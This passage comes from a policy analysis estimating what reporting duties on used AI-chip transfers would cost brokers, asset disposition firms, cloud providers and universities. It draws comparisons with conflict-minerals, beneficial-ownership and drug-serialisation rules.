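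Suppose the broker earns a 5 per cent commission, or $8,250 on this server. If one report in forty led to the loss of a later sale of the same size, the average loss would be about $206 per report, roughly the cost of the paperwork for a verified report. Both the commission and the one-in-forty rate are assumptions, and the true rate could be close to zero where sellers already see the buyer's name on the invoice. Where the rate is higher, even a batch notice could be expensive for a broker, because it also contains names.

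Reporting can also conflict with confidentiality agreements. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security recognised that contracts could prevent chip factories from analysing customers' design files, even when the files would help show what a chip could do. A reseller that has promised not to identify its customers would want legal advice before reporting them, and might have to rewrite its standard contract. That would mostly be a one-time expense, so it belongs in the fixed cost.

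A data breach could do more damage, because thieves and smugglers could use a stolen serial-level or verified report to find servers worth $165,000 each. Verified reports would also expose information about the buyers' owners. A batch notice would expose less because it gives no location. The government would hold one copy of these records and the filers would probably hold others, some on office computers at very small firms. BIS allows less than a minute for its existing five-year record retention requirement, which may be enough to save a file but not to keep it secure for five years. There is no good basis for estimating the chance of a breach.

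A buyer might also lie to the reseller about its ownership, claiming that its parent company is in Singapore when it is actually in China. BIS has seen persistent attempts to evade its chip controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and someone with two and a quarter hours for the checks is unlikely to uncover a well-made shell company. The reseller would then file a false report in good faith.

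How much trouble this causes depends on what the law expects the reseller to have noticed. Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* says BIS applies a "high probability" standard, under which a seller can be responsible without being certain that a buyer will divert the goods. BIS highlighted the standard when it announced a $5.8 million settlement with a US company. If the penalty were that large, a chance of about one in 28,000 of incurring it would add $210 to the expected cost of a sale. A small broker would probably face a much smaller penalty for a bad report, but even that could ruin it.

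If a seller notices a warning sign, BIS expects it to investigate. If the seller cannot resolve the doubt, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. If transfer reports came with the same expectation, the seven-day wait in the example could become much longer, and many resellers would presumably find another buyer.

Small firms may be especially likely to make mistakes. Export Compliance Daily's *Smaller Firms Still Surprisingly Naive About Export Compliance Obligations, Panel Says* (2025) quotes a speaker who called small and medium-sized firms trading with Russia "much more ill-equipped to understand due diligence". The speaker credited BIS with investing heavily in guidance for smaller businesses. But according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department now emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. A small reseller that gets less help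 from the agency can pay a lawyer instead. This reduces the risk of errors but raises the reseller's fixed cost, which it may have to spread over only a handful of sales a year.

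## What have similar reporting duties cost?

Other US businesses have already had to file reports much like the ones proposed for chips. Manufacturers have traced minerals through their supply chains, small companies have named their owners, and pharmacies are starting to check a serial number on every pack of medicine. In some cases researchers later asked the firms what they had spent, so we can compare the cost forecasts with the firms' answers.

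### Conflict minerals

A 2010 law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to make public companies investigate and disclose whether any tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold in their products might come from mines controlled by armed groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A company finds out by questioning its suppliers, who have to question theirs. A verified report would similarly make a chip reseller depend on the buyer's answers about its owners.

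Forecasts of the first-year cost ranged from $71.2 million to $16 billion. The lowest was the SEC's early estimate, according to Thomasnet's *Dodd-Frank Regulations found 100X more costly than SEC estimate*, a press release promoting a rival figure of $7.93 billion from Tulane University. Tulane drew partly on an electronics trade group's survey of manufacturers. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a lobbying organisation, expected $9.4 billion to $16 billion. Manufacturers had an interest in high estimates because high costs were the main argument against the rule. In its final rule of 2012, the SEC estimated $3 billion to $4 billion.

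Schwartz and Nelson (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Conflict Minerals Rule*, call that final figure baseless. They found that the SEC built it mainly by combining the NAM and Tulane models, without good evidence for the inputs. NAM, for example, surveyed some of its members and concluded that each company had at least 2,000 direct suppliers. It assumed that changing the contract with each supplier would take two hours at $50 an hour. Multiplied across 5,994 companies, that came to $1.2 billion for contract changes alone.

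Tulane surveyed companies in June 2014, after the first conflict minerals reports were due, and scaled up the 112 responses to the 1,300 companies that had to comply. MSCI's *SEC's Conflict Minerals Rule Cost $709.7 Million* (2014) gives the average cost as $545,962 per company.

| Forecast of first-year cost | Amount | Compared with $709.7 million |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, early estimate | $71.2 million | A tenth |
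| SEC, final rule | $3–4 billion | 4 to 6 times as high |
| Tulane, 2011 | $7.93 billion | 11 times as high |
| NAM | $9.4–16 billion | 13 to 23 times as high |

The Race to the Bottom's *Cost of Compliance with SEC Conflict Minerals Rule High* says the SEC came "quite close" to the survey result, far closer than Tulane. That is true in dollars if it refers to the SEC's early estimate, but that estimate was proportionally about as far below the survey result as Tulane's was above it.

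The survey result is uncertain. Fewer than one in ten companies answered, and those that had spent a lot may have been more likely to respond. Posner (2015) reports the same total from a study that Tulane carried out with Assent Compliance, which sells compliance software and benefits if companies think the work is expensive. Posner gives the total as the cost of the second year of filing, but MSCI had already published it in October 2014 as the cost of the first year.

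Posner also reports that companies spent 6 million hours of their own staff time, worth $420 million, and that the rest of the total went on outside costs. The staff time works out at $70 an hour, the same rate used for chip sellers in the examples above. The Race to the Bottom reproduces figures in which information technology accounted for about $138 million, or a fifth of the total.

Most of the error in the SEC's final forecast came from overcounting the affected companies. The SEC kept the estimate of 5,994, about 4.6 times the number Tulane later used. Dividing the forecast of $3 billion to $4 billion by 5,994 gives $500,000 to $670,000 per company, a range that includes the survey average. The match is partly luck, because the forecast also included costs to suppliers that did not have to file. Still, the SEC would have come much closer to the right total if it had counted the filers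 correctly, even with a poor model of what each would do.

A forecast for chip reporting could easily go wrong in the same way. The earlier estimate of used-chip transfers ranges from about 1,000 to nearly 190,000 a year, and nobody knows how many firms make these transfers.

Companies also did less work than the forecasters expected. According to Posner, about 90 per cent of those filing full reports could not determine whether their products were free of conflict minerals. Schwartz and Nelson describe the inquiries behind the reports as largely perfunctory. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review adds that the SEC excluded chemical compounds from the rule and issued guidance in 2014 that relieved companies of audits. Companies spent only $650,000 on audits in total. The rule was cheaper than expected partly because it achieved less, and the same could happen with verified reports if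 resellers accepted whatever buyers told them.

The SEC forecast costs of $207 million to $609 million a year after the first year, roughly 7 to 15 per cent of the first-year cost. Schwartz and Nelson think these figures are as unreliable as the first-year estimate because they rest on the same inputs. A fall in costs is plausible, however, because companies do not need to rewrite their contracts or buy their software again. According to the National Law Review article, most companies left their compliance programmes unchanged in 2016 and 2017, when Congress was considering repeal.

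### Naming the owners of small companies

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small US companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Beneficial owners are the individuals who control a company or own at least 25 per cent of it. This reporting duty is the best comparison for very small filers, and the information companies had to give resembles what a verified report would require about a buyer.

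FinCEN (2025) repeats the agency's original cost forecast of $22.7 billion in the first year and $5.6 billion in each later year, counting both initial reports and updates. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) puts the number of companies originally covered at 32.6 million. An initial report would have cost each company about $670 on average.

FinCEN also broke a report down into tasks, which is more useful for chip reporting than the total.

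| Time for one company | Simple ownership | Complex ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the form and understanding the duty | 40 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Identifying owners and collecting their details | 30 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Filling in and filing the report | 20 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Total for a first report | 90 minutes | 650 minutes |
| Total for an update | 40 minutes | 170 minutes |

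For companies in between, FinCEN averages the two columns, which gives 135 minutes, or two and a quarter hours, for identifying the owners. This is the same time assumed earlier for a reseller's check on a buyer. The match supports that assumption only weakly, because FinCEN was estimating how long a company needs to identify its own owners, while a reseller has to get the same facts from someone else and decide whether to believe them.

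FinCEN puts the cost of a first report at $82 to $2,593. The lower figure equals 90 minutes of staff time at about $55 an hour. At that rate, the 650 minutes behind the higher figure would cost $593, which leaves exactly $2,000 for something other than staff time, presumably professional fees. If a used-server buyer has a complicated ownership structure, legal fees could likewise exceed the cost of the reseller's time.

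Nobody seems to have measured what US companies spent. FinCEN estimated that about $9 billion, or 40 per cent of the expected first-year cost, had accrued by the end of 2024. But it calculated this figure by applying 2024 data to its earlier forecast, so the figure can't be used to check that forecast.

Small Business Majority's *2024 Beneficial Ownership Report* (2024) polled 566 owners online and found that, of those who had already filed a report, 68 per cent thought it was easy and 18 per cent difficult. The poll ran at the end of January 2024, less than a month after filing began. People who file that early are probably well organised or have simple companies, so later filers may have struggled more.

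Many companies put off filing. Journal of Accountancy's *BOI* (2024) reports that only 9.1 million of more than 32 million had filed by early December 2024, with the main deadline on 1 January. It also reports a webinar poll of 4,427 small businesses by Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company that sells compliance services. In the poll, 37 per cent were waiting until the end of the year, 32 per cent were unsure whether they had to file and 12 per cent said they lacked the resources. People who sign up for a webinar on a filing duty are unlikely to be typical and, if anything, should know more about it than other owners. Many small chip resellers might similarly not know that a new duty applied to them.

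Companies that waited to file ended up spending the least. Court orders suspended the deadline, and in March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting all domestic companies. GAO calculates that this removed more than 99 per cent of the companies that had been covered, and recommends that the Treasury address the resulting gaps in ownership information. The Treasury disagrees. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would also delete what US owners had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The final rule saved only about $233,000 more in its first year, according to GAO's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), because the interim rule had already removed almost all of the burden.

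Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the exemption for domestic companies. If they win, these companies might have to report again, including companies that have already paid to do so once. A chip reseller would have good reason to consider the risk of similar reversals when deciding whether to buy reporting software in the first year.

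Britain has compared the actual costs of a similar duty with the forecast, a follow-up that is missing in the United States. Since 2016 it has required companies to report the "people with significant control" over them to a public register. The *Post-Implementation Review of the People with Significant Control Register* (2019), by the UK business department (BEIS), used a survey of 500 companies and found that actual costs were similar to the forecast. The mean cost was £287 (about $370 at the time), according to the law firm Gateley. That is a little over half of FinCEN's forecast average, although the two duties and the companies they cover differ.

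BEIS was reviewing its own policy, but an independent contractor ran the survey. A bigger weakness is that most companies had first filed more than two years before the January 2019 interviews and had to remember what that filing had cost them.

One reason for the low cost is that 71 per cent of the companies already kept records of their owners. The share was 62 per cent among micro and small companies and 76 per cent among medium and large ones. Chip resellers' costs would likewise be lower if their stock systems already held serial numbers and customers' details. A university that sells a cluster once every several years would be less likely to have usable records.

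Compliance in Britain rose above 99 per cent, but accuracy is harder to establish. When the reviewers compared the number of controlling people each company reported in the survey with the number on the register, only 67 per cent matched. Some of the mismatches may reflect survey mistakes or recent changes. But a government using chip reports to trace smuggled hardware would need to check their accuracy as well as whether firms had filed them.

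### Serial numbers on medicines

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 is the closest match for a serial-level report. Manufacturers mark each pack of prescription medicine with a two-dimensional barcode containing its product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date. Wholesalers and pharmacies must exchange electronic records so that a suspect pack can be traced, much as investigators might trace a smuggled H100.

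The main cost figure comes from a pilot that three contractors ran for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Providence Health Technologies' *Small Dispenser Pilot Study* (2020) followed 17 small pharmacies in Mississippi and Wisconsin as they scanned deliveries and compared the barcodes with suppliers' electronic shipping notices. It concluded that a pharmacy could spend more than $15,000 a year on scanning, identifying and verifying packs. It multiplied that figure by 67,000 pharmacies and other dispensers to estimate a national cost of more than $1 billion a year.

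That total is a weak estimate. The 67,000 include large chains and hospitals, whose costs could be very different from those of a small pharmacy. The contractors also included technology firms, which might hope to sell pharmacies a solution. On the other hand, the pilot may have missed the pharmacies that would find the duty hardest. Seven of the 24 pharmacies that began it dropped out because they didn't have the staff to continue.

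The cost per item was low. Independent pharmacies in the pilot scanned about 3,030 items a month, so $15,000 a year would be roughly 41 cents an item, which pays for 21 seconds of work at $70 an hour. Recording a chip's serial number costs $2.33, more than five times as much, in the earlier example, which is based on someone taking two minutes to look the number up in software and copy it into a report. Standard barcodes on servers, with a file linking each one to the chips inside, could bring the cost of recording a chip closer to that of scanning a medicine pack.

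The pharmacies had more trouble with exceptions. When a barcode was missing or unreadable, the software prompted staff to photograph the pack, which interrupted their work and raised labour costs. Only five of the 31 wholesalers that supplied the pharmacies sent electronic shipping notices, and one of those five took part only partly because it found the cost prohibitive. Providence Health Technologies reports that many of the notices lacked required data. A chip reseller would face the same problem if it bought a server from an owner who supplied no serial numbers or wrong ones.

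Thirteen years after the Drug Supply Chain Security Act passed, there is still no settled estimate of what small pharmacies spend to comply with it. FDA's *Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) Assessment of Small Dispensers* says Congress required an independent study of whether the necessary technology is available and whether it is prohibitively expensive for them. The National Community Pharmacists Association (NCPA, 2024), which represents 19,400 independent pharmacies, objected that the FDA's planned sample of 200 was too small. The NCPA has an interest in showing that the burden is heavy. A random sample of 200 would measure most percentages to within about seven points, but it would be much less reliable if only pharmacies with strong feelings answered.

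The deadline has moved repeatedly. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, in 2023 the FDA gave the whole supply chain an extra year, until November 2024, and then gave small pharmacies a further extension. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reports that the FDA has now started its assessment and extended some of the small-pharmacy exemptions to November 2027. The exemption covers pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time employees, which NCPA says includes about 95 per cent of independent pharmacy locations. If legislators exempted chip resellers below the same size, many brokers would not have to report.

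### Waste shipments and computing proposals

Reports of scrapped chips would more closely resemble hazardous waste records. The Environmental Protection Agency's e-Manifest system tracks each shipment from the firm that produces the waste to the site that receives it. A manifest can stay electronic only if both the transporter and the receiving site sign it electronically, so one haulier without an account can force the others to use paper. The agency charges receiving sites a fee for each manifest, with higher fees for paper. A chip registry that copied this arrangement would add a filing fee to the costs estimated so far. But the fees reveal little about what waste firms spend on their own staff and systems, so they do not help to calibrate the staff and system costs estimated above.

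In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed two rules more closely related to AI chips. One would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The other would have required quarterly reports from developers of the most powerful AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters. Commerce had finalised neither by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting proposal. By then, neither had produced filings whose cost could be compared with a forecast.

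In its comment on the second proposal, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, did request a chip registry (Chaudhry, 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*). It wanted Commerce to register the individual chips in large US clusters and make chip makers report big purchases, with information about the customer. It also wanted reports when owners of such clusters bought a significant number of resold chips.

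Chaudhry would define a large cluster as one capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, which is about 50,500 H100s at their published 8-bit speed. A provider with 64 chips would fall far below that, and most used-server sales would probably involve no covered company. But Chaudhry also asks for data centres to report the type and number of their chips, with regular updates, and sets no separate minimum. If that applied to every data centre, the small provider would have to report too. Chaudhry does not estimate the cost of either version in the comment.

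### Which ratios apply to chip sellers?

The SEC forecast that later years would cost 7 to 15 per cent as much as the first, and FinCEN forecast about 25 per cent. FinCEN expected such a sharp fall mainly because 32 million existing companies had to file at once, while later initial reports would come from new companies. Chip transfer reports would recur with every sale, so these ratios are suitable only for estimating fixed costs, where 20 per cent is a reasonable assumption. A reseller that spent $5,000 on advice, software and training in the first year would then spend $1,000 a year to keep them up to date. If a registry also required an inventory of every chip already in use, the first year would cost more, as in FinCEN's forecast.

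Individual reports should also become quicker with practice. If an experienced filer skips only the reading time in FinCEN's breakdown, a report takes 50 minutes instead of 90 for a simple company and 350 instead of 650 for a complex one, or about 55 per cent as long as the first report. A broker would benefit within weeks, but a university that files every three years might never benefit.

None of the regimes has a good figure for the share of total costs borne by small firms. The conflict minerals survey best shows how costs change with company size. Companies with revenue below $100 million spent $190,333 on average, about 35 per cent of the overall average of $545,962, according to MSCI. The smaller amount would be nearly 1 per cent of sales for a company with $20 million in revenue, while the overall average would be about 0.005 per cent for a company with $10 billion. Even the smaller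 companies in the survey were publicly traded, so the dollar amounts are far too high to use as estimates for a five-person broker, but the pattern suggests that a small reseller's fixed cost would not shrink in proportion to its sales.

The forecasts erred in both directions. The SEC's early estimate for conflict minerals was too low, while its final estimate and the industry's estimates were too high. The British forecast was about right. Costs per firm seem easier to predict than totals, but the evidence is only two cases: the British result and the conflict minerals figures after correcting the number of companies.

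| Quantity | Evidence | Value assumed for chip reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost in a later year, as a share of the first year | 7–15% (SEC forecast); 25% (FinCEN forecast) | 20% |
| Time for a later report, as a share of the first | 54–56%, derived from FinCEN's task times | 55% |
| Fixed cost for a small filer, as a share of the average filer's | 35% (conflict minerals survey) | One third |
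| Possible error in the cost per firm | Small in Britain; small for conflict minerals after correcting the number of filers | Half to double |
| Possible error in the national total | Final SEC forecast 4 to 6 times too high; early one 10 times too low | A fifth to five times |

The last two ranges are judgements and could be too narrow. The range should extend higher for an estimate that counts only the minutes needed to complete a form, because such an estimate could omit costs as large as those missing from the SEC's first figure. An estimate from a trade association or a compliance vendor is more likely to be too high, especially if it assumes that every firm will do everything the rule requires.

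## What would brokers and asset disposition firms pay?

The estimates below are for two invented firms. One is a broker with five staff that makes 200 sales a year totaling 1,500 AI chips, so a typical sale is about one eight-chip server. The other is an asset disposition firm that takes in 5,000 chips a year through 40 collections from clients. The broker may never see the chips it sells, whereas the disposition firm has its chips on site and already records much of what a transfer report would require.

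### What a broker knows about a sale

SERI, the organisation behind the R2v3 electronics recycling standard, defines brokering as arranging delivery of equipment directly to the next company without physically receiving it. According to SERI's *Broker Transaction Sheet Guidance* (2024), a brokered shipment usually leaves three records: an invoice from the supplier, a shipping document and an invoice to the buyer. An auditor may also be able to trace serial numbers, but only if the contract required them.

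A broker could fill in a batch notice from its invoices. For a serial-level report, it would have to ask the seller for the serial numbers and couldn't check them against the hardware, so a wrong digit might go unnoticed until the buyer resold the server.

A broker that gets an invoice from the seller and sends one to the buyer has usually bought and resold the server, perhaps within an afternoon, so it would have to file its own report as a seller. A broker that only introduces the two sides would not have to file, but the seller might expect it to prepare the report in return for its commission. Under the model's assumptions, the broker prepares all 200 reports.

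A broker that buys and resells has some protection against losing its customers, because the supplier's report lists the broker as the buyer. The broker lists the real buyer in its own report, and only the government sees both. This works for a batch notice, but a serial-level report must also include the chips' new location. Because the server goes straight to the real buyer, the supplier would have to enter that buyer's address. Some suppliers already know the address from the shipping document, so they would learn nothing new from the report.

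If one report in forty led to the loss of a later sale, as assumed earlier, the broker would lose five sales a year. At the prices and commission assumed below, that is about $28,000 a year, more than twice the yearly cost of serial-level paperwork. The true loss could be close to zero, so the totals below exclude it.

### Several brokers, one shipment

Brokers sometimes sell to other brokers. Suppose a cloud company sells a server to broker A, who sells it to broker B, who sells it to a university. The server changes owner three times, which generates three reports. At the serial-level cost of $54 per report worked out earlier, the three sellers would spend $162 in total. With verified reports, each seller would also have to check the next buyer, and the delays could add up if each check started only after the previous one had finished.

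Duplicate reports would also distort the government's figures. Three batch notices for the same eight chips would show 24 chips sold, and without serial numbers an official could not easily spot the duplication. A rule could instead require one report per delivery, but the filer would then need to know both the original seller and the final buyer, which brokers try to keep to themselves.

### What a disposition firm already records

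R2v3 certification is common among firms that resell AI hardware. Harrison's employer HOBI has it, and Philpot names SellGPU and exIT Technologies as others. SERI's *R2v3 The Next Evolution of the R2 Standard* (2021) requires detailed records of equipment coming in, in process and going out. The clauses quoted in *R2 Documentation Requirements* apply this duty to equipment a firm controls through possession, title or a contract, so firms that sell on a client's behalf must keep the records too.

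A certified firm must also keep a summary of its transactions. SERI's *Summary reports for tracking throughput* lists the minimum contents: the other party's name and location, the type of equipment, the quantity and the date, plus an identifier for each outgoing shipment. This summary is nearly a batch notice, and the main gap is that it may not name the chip model, because "type of equipment" could just mean "server".

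Serial numbers are harder to report. Disposition firms record them when they wipe data, and SERI's *R2v3 Formal Interpretation #1.0* (2022) recommends that wiping software read the number automatically and rejects simple spreadsheets typed up by an operator. But wiping is for devices that keep data when the power is off, and an AI chip's main memory does not. A sample disposition report from the vendor SiliconX marks wiping as not applicable for all 24 GPUs it lists. A wiping certificate might therefore identify every drive in a server but none of its AI chips.

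Testing fills most of this gap. SERI's *R2 Guidance & Knowledge Base* requires certified firms to test components sold for reuse and verify that they work. Software can read an H100's serial number during the test, so the model adds only 30 seconds of work for each chip the firm resells. Some client contracts already require a list of serial numbers, which would reduce the added work further.

R2v3 helps less with reporting a chip's new location. SERI's *R2v3 Appendix Applicability Guidance* (2020) exempts tested, working products from downstream control, so the firm has the buyer's address but may not know which data centre will house the chips. Asking the buyer would take extra time, which the model includes in filing time.

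The 40 collections need reports too if the firm buys the chips. The client owes these reports, but it has hired the firm to handle this sort of work, so the model assumes the firm prepares them. It also assumes the deadline is late enough that the serial numbers read during testing can be used in both the client's report and the firm's own. If the client had to report on the day of collection, someone would have to record all 5,000 serial numbers an extra time, costing about $11,700 a year at two minutes a chip.

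### Scrap, harvested parts and mixed pallets

Chips often leave a disposition firm in different groups than they arrived in. In SiliconX's sample report, three servers become 22 GPUs graded A, B or C for resale, two GPUs for recycling and three bare chassis. If each grade went to a different buyer, one collection would lead to three sales and a scrap load.

A stock system may also count parts differently from a chip registry. The firm may record a board of eight H100s as one item, so a batch notice copied from its stock list could report one chip instead of eight. With mixed pallets, a client may describe the load as used servers without knowing that some contain AI chips. The firm would find the chips only when it sorted the load, and someone would then have to correct the client's report.

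The model assumes that the firm scraps one chip in ten, or 500 a year, and sends them to recyclers in ten loads. The R2v3 clauses require the firm to document that shipments of controlled scrap are legal, up to final disposal or the first certified facility. It can do that without listing serial numbers, but a registry would need the serial number of each destroyed chip to keep its records current.

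If reading a dead chip's label takes 15 minutes, as assumed earlier, reading the labels of 500 scrapped chips would cost the firm $8,750 a year. Recording the 4,500 resold chips would cost only $2,625. The firm could save some filing time by sending fewer, larger loads, but SERI forbids storing controlled scrap for more than a year.

### Screening that both firms already do

Export law already forbids brokers and asset disposition firms to make a sale they know is illegal, or to avoid finding out whether it is. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven warning signs. Several apply to domestic buyers, including a home address on an order too large for personal use, a company with almost no online presence, and an unknown installation address.

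Another warning sign is a customer that received no exports of advanced chips before October 2022. A large share of honest buyers would fit that description. Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*, a guide from an infrastructure company, says more than 300 new cloud providers entered the market in 2025, and small providers are the main buyers of used chips. A seller that refused every customer with this warning sign would lose much of its business, so it has to investigate them further.

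BIS also suggests asking for the location of the buyer's ultimate parent, a signed end-user certification and the address where the chips will be installed. If the buyer plans to resell, BIS suggests asking for the next customer's name and address. Brokers therefore face some pressure to reveal their customers even without a reporting duty.

A firm that followed all this advice would already have most of the information needed for a verified report. But much of the guidance consists of recommendations, and BIS directs its checks especially at new customers outside a listed group of mostly allied countries. A broker selling to a university in Ohio may do little more than search for its name on the restricted-party lists. The November rule demands more from firms that sell chips abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule's data-centre control also covers later transfers by people who had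 no part in the original export. The estimates below count only the cost of the work a report would add to existing screening.

### The assumptions

In the model, the average used chip is worth $15,000, between the usual prices of an A100 and an H100. The broker therefore handles $22.5 million of hardware a year. At an assumed commission of 5 per cent, it earns $1.125 million a year, or $5,625 a sale.

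The disposition firm resells 4,500 chips in 150 sales, for $67.5 million. Introl says such firms take 15 to 25 per cent of the resale price, but gives no source. The model uses the low end, 15 per cent, because a percentage of a $165,000 server pays for far more work than the same percentage of a laptop. That gives a gross margin of $10.1 million. If transport and testing took half of it, the costs below would double as percentages of margin.

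| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's first-year fixed cost: batch / serial-level / verified | Half | $1,000 / $5,000 / $10,000 | Double |
| Disposition firm's first-year fixed cost: batch / serial-level / verified | Half | $3,000 / $15,000 / $30,000 | Double |
| Preparing a quarterly batch notice | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Filing any other report | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
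| Serial number of a brokered chip | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Serial number of a chip the disposition firm resells | No added time | 30 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Serial number of a scrapped chip | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Check on a buyer | 15 minutes | 2¼ hours if new, 15 minutes if not | 4 hours |
| Broker's sales that collapse during checks | None | 2 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
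| Disposition firm's sales that checks delay by a week | None | 25 of 150 | 75 of 150 |

The low and central filing times come from BIS's estimates for its own forms. The times of 2¼ and four hours for checks come from FinCEN's ownership reporting estimates. The broker's fixed cost is a third of the disposition firm's, and fixed costs fall by 80 per cent after the first year, following the ratios derived earlier. Staff time costs $70 an hour, as before. Everything else in the table is an assumption, including that half of sales go to new buyers.

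### What each firm would pay

| | First year: central (low–high) | Later year: central (low–high) |
|---|---|---|
| Broker, batch notice | $1,600 ($600–4,200) | $800 ($200–2,600) |
| Broker, serial-level report | $15,500 ($4,100–32,800) | $11,500 ($2,100–24,800) |
| Broker, verified report | $49,300 ($10,100–155,000) | $41,300 ($6,100–139,000) |
| Disposition firm, batch notice | $3,600 ($1,600–8,200) | $1,200 ($400–3,400) |
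| Disposition firm, serial-level report | $33,400 ($9,400–72,000) | $21,400 ($3,400–48,000) |
| Disposition firm, verified report | $139,000 ($19,500–377,000) | $115,000 ($7,500–329,000) |

The low figure in each range assumes that everything goes well and the high figure that everything goes badly, so the true cost is probably well inside the range. The figures leave out penalties for mistakes and data breaches, and any customers the broker might lose by revealing their names.

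The next table gives the central estimates relative to the size of each firm's business, with the first year before the slash and a later year after it.

| | Cost per chip | Share of sales | Share of gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker, batch notice | $1.04 / $0.51 | 0.007% / 0.003% | 0.14% / 0.07% |
| Broker, serial-level report | $10.33 / $7.67 | 0.07% / 0.05% | 1.4% / 1.0% |
| Broker, verified report | $33 / $28 | 0.22% / 0.18% | 4.4% / 3.7% |
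| Disposition firm, batch notice | $0.71 / $0.23 | 0.005% / 0.002% | 0.04% / 0.01% |
| Disposition firm, serial-level report | $6.68 / $4.28 | 0.05% / 0.03% | 0.33% / 0.21% |
| Disposition firm, verified report | $28 / $23 | 0.21% / 0.17% | 1.4% / 1.1% |

Even the verified report would cost the broker only about 0.2 per cent of sales, but that is about 4 per cent of its gross margin, because it keeps only a twentieth of the sale price. The staff time comes to 400 hours a year, or roughly one day a week for one of its five people.

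The effect on profit could be even larger. Five people each working 2,000 hours a year at $70 an hour cost $700,000. Assuming rent, insurance and other overheads took another $225,000, the broker would have $200,000 left, and a later year of verified reports would cost the equivalent of a fifth of that. Profit would fall by less if staff could do the work in quiet hours, since the broker already pays their wages.

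### Which assumptions matter most

The cost of the broker's serial-level reports depends most on how long each one takes to file. If each report took three minutes, the later-year cost would drop from $11,500 to $5,200. If each took an hour, it would rise to $18,500. The later-year cost of batch notices also depends mostly on preparation time, but even eight hours a quarter would cost the broker only about $2,200 a year in staff time.

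With verified reports, lost sales and buyer checks affect the broker's cost about equally. Its later-year cost would fall from $41,300 to $30,000 if it lost no sales and rise to $86,300 if it lost ten. Spending four hours checking every buyer would instead raise the cost to nearly $80,000.

In later years, the disposition firm's serial-level cost depends most on the time it spends on scrapped chips. Cutting that time from 15 minutes per chip to two would save about $7,600 of the $21,400. Its verified cost depends mostly on delays, because an average sale is 30 chips worth $450,000. At the financing cost and price decline used earlier, delaying a sale by a week costs about $3,100. The firm would pay $37,500 in a later year with no delays and about $270,500 with 75 delays. These figures assume that the firm owns its stock. If it sold on a client's behalf, the client would bear most of the loss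 from delays.

### Would fixed costs drive out the smallest dealers?

Little has been published on the size or earnings of chip dealers. What disposition firms spend on certification gives a rough idea of the fixed costs they can bear. The R2 Consultant's *The Complete Guide to R2 Certification (2026)* (2026) says that more than 900 facilities have R2 certification and that getting it costs $15,000 to $50,000 in total. A consultant has some reason to make certification sound manageable, and most of these facilities probably handle few AI chips or none. Still, a firm that has paid that much for certification is unlikely to give up a profitable line of business over reporting costs of $15,000 in the first year and $3,000 a year afterwards.

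SERI does not certify firms that broker only working devices and unrestricted material, so a broker specialising in working AI servers may never have had to build an audited record system. The five-person broker in the model could probably afford any of the three designs at the central estimates. At the high estimate, verified reports would cost it 12 to 14 per cent of its gross margin, which might lead it to deal in other hardware instead.

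Dealers that sell AI servers only occasionally are the most likely to leave the market. A general IT dealer that sold two a year at the model's commission would earn $11,250. First-year fixed costs would take 9 per cent of that for batch notices, 44 per cent for serial-level reports and 89 per cent for verified reports. To keep these costs below 5 per cent of its commission, a dealer would need to sell 4, 18 or 36 servers a year respectively.

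These thresholds assume that every dealer pays the same fixed cost. An occasional seller could spend less by reading the instructions itself or paying a filing service for each report. It might also accept a poor return in the first year, because the fixed cost of serial-level reporting would fall to $1,000 after that. But if it expected to sell only two AI servers a year, it could reasonably refer those customers to a specialist.

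## What would small cloud providers and universities pay?

Cloud providers and universities buy AI chips to use them and mostly sell them only when they upgrade, so they would file far fewer reports than a dealer. The estimates below are for two more invented owners. One is a cloud provider with 2,000 chips that replaces 500 each year and sells the old ones in ten sales. The other is a university with 300 chips spread across its departments that makes ten transfers a year of four chips each.

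The provider's ordinary sales are easy to report because it has run the servers for years and its own software can list the serial numbers. A provider of this size outside the United States may also have practice in checking who owns a company, because the November rule caps rentals to Chinese customers at about 760 H100s. That is well under half of a fleet of 2,000 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count together, so the provider can't avoid the cap by spreading a customer over several sites.

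### Leases, leasebacks and repossessions

Many small providers don't own their chips outright. A provider short of cash can lease chips or borrow against them, and SemiAnalysis expected financing to be one of the biggest obstacles to new AI computing by the middle of 2026.

If a change of holder counts as a transfer, a lease requires two reports. The leasing company files one when it delivers the servers, and the provider files the other when it returns them. A return costs less to report than a sale because the provider already knows the leasing company and isn't waiting on a sale whose price could fall.

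In a sale and leaseback, the provider sells its servers to a finance company and rents them back the same day, while the chips stay in the same racks. A badly worded rule could require one report for the sale and another for the lease. The ownership check could also be awkward, because the buyer is often a company set up for a single deal. Barkr describes a reported $2 billion Nvidia investment in xAI made through a company created to acquire GPUs and lease them back. Tracing the investors behind such a company could easily take the four hours that FinCEN allows for complex ownership.

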